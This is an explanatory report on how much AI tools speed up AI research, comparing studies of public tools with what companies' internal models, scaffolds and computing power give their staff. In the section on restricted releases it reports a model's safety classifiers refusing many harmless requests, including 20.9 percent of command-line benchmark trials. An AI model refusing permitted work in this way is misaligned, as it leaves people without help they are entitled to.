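# The gap between research uplift from public AI tools and from AI companies' unreleased models

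## What is compared: uplift outside and inside AI companies

Companies that develop AI models use those models in their own research. Their staff use AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task step by step, to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This work helps produce the next generation of models. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a person's or team's output compared with the same people working without it, so an uplift of 2x means twice the output. If uplift among AI researchers is large, models improve faster, and the better models may raise uplift again.

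Much of the public evidence comes from studies outside AI companies, which estimate how much recruited programmers or scientists gain from tools that anyone can buy. Readers then apply the results to AI companies, whose staff use stronger models, in-house software built around them and far more computing power. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. The argument suits Anthropic, which holds such evidence, but critics also have trouble judging the speedup from public evidence. In April 2026, an analyst at the AI safety group Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* of having to extrapolate from public models to a much better one that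 Anthropic had not released.

### Four quantities that go by the name of uplift

Speed uplift is how many times longer a person's AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI, after they change which tasks they do. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective working hours. Overall progress speedup is how many times faster a company's models improve because of AI, given that progress also depends on computing power.

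The example of an invented researcher, Ines, shows how far apart these can be. Her numbers are adapted from an example in a May note on task substitution by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Ines works 40 hours a week at an AI company. She spends half her time coding experiments and half on analysis, which here means reading, planning and interpretation. She then gets an AI agent that cuts the time she needs to code an experiment from five hours to one but doesn't help with her analysis.

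| Task | Hours each, without AI | Number per week, without AI | Hours each, with AI | Number per week, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding an experiment | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Analysis | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Without AI, her new week of 20 experiments and 20 analyses would take 120 hours. She does it in 40, so her speed uplift is 3x.

The value of her work rises by less than 3x, though. Suppose, as METR does in its example, that the value of a week is the square root of the product of the two task counts, so that experiments and analysis are each worth little without the other. Her old week is then worth about 8.9 and her new one 20, a value uplift of 2.24x. She codes five times as many experiments but does no more analysis. The 3x figure also counts each new experiment as the five hours it would once have taken, and when experiments took that long, Ines chose to do only four.

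METR adds a lower figure, the time saved on the old mix of tasks. With AI, Ines could finish her old week in 24 hours, a gain of 1.67x. If people divide their time sensibly, and under some further simplifying assumptions, value uplift lies between the old-task figure and the speed figure. So an investigator's choice of tasks can raise or lower the measured uplift even when the AI tool is the same.

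Speed uplift can rise without any rise in value uplift. Say Ines gives up one experiment and spends the hour having her agent build a dashboard for her data, which would have taken her 40 hours by hand. Her speed uplift rises from 3x to about 3.9x, but if the dashboard is worth no more to her project than the experiment she dropped, her value uplift stays the same. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", meaning things people do only because AI has made them much quicker. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to the METR note, that these tasks can make time savings overstate the gain in value by any factor. One of them describes using an AI agent to build apps that would once have taken months. The same author had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps were not worth much. Respondents to METR's survey of 349 technical workers in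 early 2026 also reported larger gains in speed than in value, with a median of 3x for speed and medians from 1.4x to 2x for value.

Researcher uplift measures the gain in time. Redwood Research calls it "serial labor acceleration" and defines it as how many times faster all of a company's employees would have to become at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be indifferent between that speedup and having AI. Ines would need about 89 hours a week without AI to match what she now produces in 40, so her researcher uplift is 2.24x, the same as her value uplift. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the two are equal whenever doubling every task doubles the value. This may not hold for research. If doubling Ines's hours raised the value of her work by only 75 percent, her value uplift would be about 1.9x while her researcher uplift stayed at 2.24x.

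Giving researchers more time also helps more than adding researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares a 10x researcher uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Ten times the staff would achieve less, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. The share of work that AI does is a different measure from uplift. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code its staff merged as of May 2026, but that does not make the staff five times as productive, since the remaining work may take most of the time.

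Even if everyone at Ines's company gained as much as she does, its models would not improve 2.24 times as fast. Experiments need chips, and faster researchers do not give the company more of them. Part of the improvement also comes from larger training runs, which do not depend on how quickly anyone codes. With the constants that Redwood Research prefers (the formula comes later), a researcher uplift of 2.24x gives an overall progress speedup of about 1.4x, compared with Ines's honest answer of "three times". Other constants that it finds somewhat plausible give 1.2x to 1.5x.

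Estimates of AI uplift can seem to conflict because they measure different things. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was accelerating its overall progress by well under 2x. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, later estimated that researcher uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2x. Kwa says the two estimates mostly concern different quantities and could well both be right.

### What company staff have that the public does not

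An internal model is one that a company's staff use before its public release, or one that is never released. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had a model it did not plan to release. The model was apparently more powerful than Mythos, which until then was the company's most powerful publicly known model.

The release lag is the time between a model's first use by company staff and its public availability, and it has no end if the company never releases the model. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026 about their output with Mythos Preview. Outsiders could read about the model in April but could not buy access to it.

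A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and helper agents. It lets the model apply a fix to broken code, run the program, read the error message and try again, whereas in a plain chat window the model can only suggest the fix. AI companies can connect a scaffold to systems that no outsider can reach. Favaro and Clark describe a routine upgrade at Anthropic that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag, which would normally take two to three days. A customer with the same model but no such cluster can't make that particular gain.

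Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. With more of it, a researcher can let an agent work for longer or set many agents on a problem at once. In one Anthropic project, a group of agents worked for a combined 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety and used about $18,000 of computing power, some of it presumably for the experiments themselves. Few people who pay for a coding tool would spend that on one question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who puts the companies' advantage in computing power at "like 10,000x". This figure comes from a social media post and isn't a measurement, but a large advantage would let company staff do more even with a model that everyone has.

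### Three gaps in one comparison

Suppose an outside study reports an uplift of 1.5x and a company reports 3x for its own staff. The two figures differ in at least three ways: the tools, the people and their tasks, and the date. Only the difference in tools is a gap between public and internal AI, so better AI may not explain all of the extra uplift.

People in outside studies may gain more or less from the same tool than AI researchers would. METR's survey used a convenience sample in which 37 percent were academics or PhD students, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed replied. Respondents at startups reported higher gains than others, and METR's own employees reported the lowest of any group, so the direction of the error is unclear. The tasks studied matter as much as the people. In a February update on its trial with software developers, METR (2026) reported that some no longer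 wanted to take part because they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The trial was losing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so its estimate was probably too low, even though the developers used their everyday tools.

Comparing results from different dates can also be misleading. METR's survey respondents gave a median value uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. These figures are recollections and guesses, but if they are roughly right, a study that takes a year to publish is out of date by as much as many of the differences that people want to explain. Company staff may also have a model months before outsiders get it, but this release lag is a difference in tools, since it can exist even when both groups are measured on the same day.

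In an invented example, the difference between the outside study's 1.5x and the company survey's 3x could break down as follows. If the outside study were repeated in the month of the company's survey, it would give 1.8x. If the company's researchers used the same public tools for their usual work, the figure would rise to 2.25x. Only the rest of the increase, from 2.25x to 3x, would come from internal models, scaffolds and inference compute. The company's AI would therefore increase uplift by a factor of 1.33 over public tools, rather than the factor of 2 given by the raw comparison. With other numbers, the raw comparison could just as easily understate the gap, for instance if the outside study had recruited startup founders who gain unusually much.

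This split is slightly oversimplified, because people who are good at directing agents may gain more from a better model than others do, so the size of the tool gap may depend on who uses the tools. The split also assumes that both studies measure the same quantity. Comparing speed uplift outside AI companies with researcher uplift inside them could make the gap seem to disappear. METR has suggested running the same survey inside the major AI companies, which would remove differences in wording and date, but staff there would still differ from METR's respondents in more than their tools.

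### Why the number matters

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, ties a commitment to a threshold for automated research. Under the version that took effect on July 8, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

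Dramatic acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that a continued trend would probably bring still greater acceleration. Meeting both conditions calls for measures including ambitious security projects, close logging of the company's own AI development, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews.

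Doubling progress here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would therefore need roughly the 81-fold gain of two ordinary years. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Anthropic notes that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. With Redwood Research's constants, doubling progress would take a researcher uplift of about 5.3x.

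An outsider's estimate could therefore be far below the threshold when a company crosses it. Suppose the best study of public tools finds Ines's 2.24x, while researchers with internal models are really at 5.3x. The outsider would calculate a progress speedup of 1.4x and conclude that the threshold is some way off, when the company has just reached it. Conversely, anyone who mistakes Ines's 3x speed uplift for a progress speedup will conclude that the threshold has been crossed when it has not.

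Measuring the models instead of the researchers runs into the same problem. Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that the rate of improvement had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that this argument fails once the scores of internal models are added. Mowshowitz also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR had access to Anthropic's non-public data, and in November 2026 its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace there at about twice the earlier rate. Cotra takes this as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

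## What studies of publicly available tools have found

Studies of public AI tools report results ranging from a 19 percent slowdown in early 2025 to self-reported speed gains of 3x a year later. The studies differ in whom they studied, what they measured, and how old the tools were.

### The slowdown of early 2025

METR found the slowdown in its first randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The participants were 16 experienced open-source programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of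 the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, which is an uplift of about 0.84x. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers listed their tasks before they knew which ones they could use AI for, so the result is closer to the old-task figure in Ines's example than to her 3x.

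The developers did not notice the slowdown. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long those tasks took, so their error about AI was not simply a result of being bad at judging time.

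In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the size of those projects.

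Staff at an AI company may also know a large code base well, so some of these obstacles could apply to them. But they also write small new experiments, and Becker and colleagues considered their results consistent with a substantial speedup on small new projects. The 0.84x figure doesn't indicate how much staff gain from models nearly two years newer. The finding about self-perception is less out of date, because a newer model doesn't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without it.

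### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, again letting developers choose their own tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time per task with AI was -18 percent for the returning developers (interval -38 to +9 percent) and -4 percent for the new ones (interval -15 to +9 percent). These are uplifts of about 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include no effect.

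METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to do half their tasks without AI and others withheld tasks from the study. Developers who expected to gain more from AI had more reason to do either. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

The developers who did join could choose which tasks to submit. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others left some tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR could compare times only on the tasks that developers submitted and finished.

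An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With AI, six of them take 1.9 hours each and the other four take half an hour each. Across all ten, AI reduces the work from 20 hours to 13.4, an uplift of 1.5x. If the developer keeps the four tasks with large gains out of the trial, the work measured falls only from 12 hours to 11.4, an uplift of 1.05x. Suppose also that a colleague has ten similar tasks and could do each in half an hour with AI, but refuses to take part. The true uplift for the two developers together is 2.2x, while the trial's result is still 1.05x.

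Better tools would not fix this, because developers would have more reason to refuse if the tools were stronger. The shortfall comes from missing people and tasks, not from a company's stronger internal models. A company that ran the same trial on its own staff would probably get even more refusals, at least if they relied on AI as heavily as Anthropic's staff do.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to report how long each task took.

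The size of the bias is uncertain. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data and estimated that AI cut time by 6 percent overall. The estimate was 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25 percent for the developer with the largest estimated gain. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones were near the top of the observed range. This raised the estimated time saving to about 20 percent, a 1.25x speedup. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, but the calculation still relies on the tasks that developers submitted. If many of the missing tasks were like the one that takes 20 hours by hand and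 2 with AI, the true figure could be much higher.

### What technical workers believe they gain

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. Respondents to METR's survey, which ran from February to April 2026, reported median uplifts of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value. The 349 respondents included 71 researchers, 87 software engineers, and a larger group from universities. Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

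METR asked about value in three ways: how long respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and third answers should match, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced about half the value in one, but they differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people have to coordinate, but did not clearly find this. Respondents therefore seem to have only a rough idea of their own uplift.

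There are also reasons to think their answers are too high. METR knows of only one study that compared the same people's beliefs and measured results for the same quantity. In that study, METR's own first trial, developers overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. The survey is only loosely comparable to the trial, but its respondents recalled a value uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, when the trial was under way. The trial's developers had forecast time savings equivalent to about 1.3x, and their measured result was 0.84x.

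In that trial, developers believed afterwards that their uplift had been 1.25x, about 1.5 times the measured figure. If survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, a reported 2x would mean an actual uplift of about 1.3x. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the error has grown or shrunk as the tools have improved.

METR also examined the seven respondents who reported a value uplift of 10x or more on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two others because they did not fit its sense of what agents can do. People with strong views about AI may also have been more likely to finish the survey.

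METR leans towards thinking that its own staff gave low estimates because they knew about the first trial and lowered their answers closer to the truth. But they may have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with the work they do.

The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit from employees' extra output.

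The engineers and researchers in the sample probably do similar work to AI company staff, so their answers are a reasonable first guess at what those staff would report with the same tools. The companies' own staff surveys, discussed later, also depend on people's guesses about working without AI. METR advises companies to ask about the value of work rather than its speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively.

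### Records of ordinary work

Work records don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to give up AI, but it is hard to know how much the recorded output is worth. Researchers often count merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone has accepted into a project.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, while the company was introducing Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers run by typing commands. Engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted throughout the four months.

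These engineers already had an AI assistant in their code editors, so the 24 percent is the agents' uplift over older AI tools. The uplift over no AI could well be larger. The engineers also chose whether to adopt the agents, and adopters may have differed from non-adopters in ways the statistical analysis did not correct for. Earlier studies that observed AI use directly found increases from a few percent to more than 60 percent.

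Microsoft is more like an AI company than an open-source project is, since its engineers work full-time on private code with colleagues. But most of them presumably don't train AI models, and 24 percent more pull requests may not mean 24 percent more value.

Other steps in the work can also limit the gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records from 718 firms and found that agents made coding more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. Code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An AI company whose agents write far more code could run into the same problem unless it also speeds up review.

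In June 2026, a US export control directive made it possible to study the effect of a single model by suspending access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, starting three days after its release. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from -1.4 to +4.3.

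The paper's title claims more than this result supports. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7 percent of their pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 percentage points. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95 percent of their pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge in this data mostly means that the developer was satisfied.

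The number of merged pull requests is a better test because it can keep rising. For six other upgrades in 2026, Hua compared developers who switched to the new model with developers who did not. In the week after the upgrade, the switchers' merged pull requests rose by 2.4 percent relative to the others, with an interval from -4.9 to +10.2 percent. This is evidence against a large immediate jump in the number of code changes. The comparison would not detect larger or more valuable code changes, or gains that take more than a week to appear.

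For AI companies, the main lesson of Hua's results is not to infer uplift from benchmark scores. An internal model may score well above any public one, but its score alone does not show how much more work the staff get done with it.

### A controlled comparison of two 2026 models

The newest controlled study is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a 1.8x speedup.

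This design avoids the main problems of the second trial. Nobody had to work without AI, and METR set the task, so participants could not hold back the work that AI would help with most. But because the pilot had no group working without AI, it can't measure the uplift over no AI. The total uplift with Fable 5 would be 1.8x if Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, and 3.6x if Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed.

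METR's and Hua's results may both be right. Hua's users fell back on Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6, so they probably lost less. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and a better model could greatly speed up a demanding optimisation task without changing how many routine pull requests people merge.

Of these studies, the pilot comes closest to the work of an AI company's engineers, who have good reason to make training code run faster. It also compares a newer model with an older one, which is similar to comparing an internal model with a public one. But it covers only one task, which suits AI well because running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try many changes and keep those that help. Much of a researcher's work can't be tested so quickly.

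### What models can do on their own

METR's November evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research and updated METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

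These results show that models can do substantial technical work alone, but they don't measure uplift. A 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean the model saves someone 27 hours. Suppose a researcher gives the model a 27-hour task, spends three hours checking the result, and has to do the whole task by hand if the model has failed. With a 50 percent success rate, the researcher needs 16.5 hours on average, an uplift of 1.6x. If checking takes 14 hours, the average is 27.5 hours, slightly longer than doing the task by hand.

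Time horizons also grow much faster than reported uplift. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, while the median value uplift in METR's survey rose by a factor of only about 1.5 between March 2025 and March 2026.

The number of hours is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's time horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to the new tasks, an estimated horizon of 27 hours could be between about 12 and 62 hours.

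Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

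Like Ines, researchers at an AI company may therefore get a lot of help with writing code for experiments and less with deciding which experiments to run. Their uplift depends on how they divide their time between these two tasks, and tests of models alone cannot measure that.

### How old the tools were

The tools in most of these studies were several months old when the studies came out. The ages in the table below run from the start of the period studied or, for METR's pilot, from the release of Fable 5. Participants often used newer tools later in a study, so some of the evidence is more recent than these ages suggest.

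| Study | Tools | Start | Publication | Age of tools at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, first METR trial | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| METR, second trial | Any public tools | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| METR, survey | Respondents' own tools | March 2026 | April 2026 or later | At least 1 month |
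| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI | January 2026 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Hua, suspension of Fable 5 | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5 months |
| METR, fixed-task pilot | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | June 2026 | November 2026 | Nearly 6 months |

At METR's latest estimated doubling time, time horizons become 2.6 to 3.2 times as long in five to six months. Fable 5 already had a public successor, Fable 5.2, when METR published its pilot. The release lag adds to these delays.

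## How company researchers' AI differs from what the public can use

An AI company's researchers can have four advantages over its customers: they get new models earlier, their models have fewer restrictions, their agents can work with the company's own code and data, and they can use more inference compute. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, and the advantages may be smaller at other companies. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind.

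### Earlier access

A newer model raises uplift partly by completing tasks that the older one fails. The earlier example was a 27-hour task that the researcher does by hand if the model fails. A public model that succeeds half the time gives an uplift of 1.6x on that task, and an internal model that succeeds 70 percent of the time would give 2.4x.

AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Exact dates are rare, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff could use an early version from February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, and offered it only to partner organisations for cybersecurity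 work.

OpenAI has held models back too. It launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, but Acharya and Delaney wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that another OpenAI model, which had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, would stay unreleased for months. In mid-2026, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to the law firm Steptoe. That October, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the 722 manuscripts came from an unreleased model.

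| Model | First use by staff | Announcement | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model | Unknown | By August 2025 | Still months away in August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Before June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (Fable 5 only), suspended from June 12 to July 1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Mid-2026 | Not at first |
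| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By August 2026 | None, but Axios reported on it in August 2026 | None planned as of August 2026 |
| OpenAI's 2026 mathematics model | By October 2026 | October 6, 2026 | Not at announcement |

The two mathematics models show that OpenAI had abilities the public lacked, but not that its staff used them to speed up AI research.

Outsiders may also get a similarly capable model rather than the one staff use. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but 15 weeks after staff began using it, the company released Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable. The US export control directive then made Fable 5 unavailable until July 1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In the first 127 days that staff had a model of this class, the public had one for about three days. The directive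 also covered foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the US, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

One of Anthropic's standard tests, which asks a model to speed up code that trains a small language model, gives an idea of how much better the internal model was. In June 2026, Anthropic re-ran the test for all recent models on identical hardware and published the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos Preview made the code 61 times as fast, and Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, made it 31 times as fast. This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview doubled anyone's research output, because the test is a single task with an easily measured goal, and the early version that staff received in February may have been weaker than the one tested.

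Government review could make release lags longer. In the week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give new models to the US government 30 days before general release. If a company complies and its staff are already using the model when the company submits it, they will have it at least 30 days before the public does.

### Restricted releases

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and gives a small number of vetted partners Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted. The safeguards use classifiers, programs that screen for prohibited topics. One classifier covers "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples are pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), software that spreads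 training over many chips, and the design of AI chips.

Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack similar safeguards. Its terms of service already ban using Claude to build competing models, so the safeguard also protects Anthropic's business, whatever its main purpose.

At launch, users could not see when this safeguard was active. In the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on such requests by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations used Claude only as much as the average customer, the safeguard would affect about 30 percent of their traffic.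 They probably use it much more, so the share would be lower, but still possibly far above 0.03 percent.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' objections that the hidden limits could prevent academics from testing the model or using it for public-interest research. A researcher who measured Fable 5's help with pretraining that week could have unknowingly tested a weakened model. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

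Under the revised policy, Anthropic's apps answer a flagged request with an Opus model, initially Opus 4.8, and tell the user about the switch. The API, which lets customers' own software use the model, blocks the request and returns a reason unless the customer has set up a fallback model. Without one, an outside researcher's automated experiment could stop partway through.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a support page that also covers Fable 5.1, still lists distributed training and chip design among the restricted topics. It adds kernel development (writing low-level chip code) for certain non-standard chips. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and memory, so a harmless request might trigger one if the agent opens a file of training code. After an app switches to Opus, it stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation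 unless the user switches back. Anthropic says the classifier for these topics had one of the lowest false positive rates among its classifiers as of September 2026.

The fallback model can be much weaker at relevant work. On the test of speeding up training code, Mythos 5 reached a 70x speedup and Opus 4.8 reached 33x, partly because Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements. A researcher who told it to continue might lose less from the fallback.

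Classifiers can also interfere with work they were not meant to block. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent. Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9 percent of trials, which Opus 4.8 then finished. As a result, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points, compared with 5.3 points for Mythos 5. The cybersecurity classifier seems more likely to have caused the refusals than the one for model development. In a post on Fable 5's return, Anthropic said it had deliberately set the safety classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger margin than in any earlier launch.

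The system card's description of the model-development safeguard lists no exempt groups. Anthropic provides Mythos 5 to partners that defend important software, and was also preparing access for vetted biology researchers. Neither programme is meant for outsiders who study or build language models. The clearest exception is Anthropic's own staff, who used Mythos 5 extensively for research and engineering before its release.

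For most other work, the public product is close to the internal one. Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80 percent. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Fable 5 had a clear advantage over Opus 4.6 in METR's fine-tuning pilot, so the safeguards evidently allow useful work on training code.

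Even frequent fallbacks might not change an outside study's result much. Suppose Fable 5 gives researchers an uplift of 2.5x and Opus 4.8 gives them 2x. If 30 percent of their work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, fell back to Opus 4.8, the overall uplift would be 2.3x. The loss would be greater for a team that builds training systems all day, or whose software stops whenever the API blocks a request.

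### Scaffolds and company context

An agent with access to a company's code, experiment logs and internal models can run experiments without a researcher explaining how the project works.

The system card for Mythos 5 includes some typical sessions. In one, a researcher wanted to test how well four model snapshots (versions saved at different points in training) could imitate a user's writing style. Claude, which had built the test in earlier sessions, found the code, got access to the internal snapshots, started all four runs and added error handling after a crash. In another, a researcher wanted to steer a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. Claude read the existing code, built new tools, ran the experiment in software the team already had and reported the results.

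Anthropic has also automated part of its code review, the step that Chen and Stratton found limited software output at other firms. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before staff merge them. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

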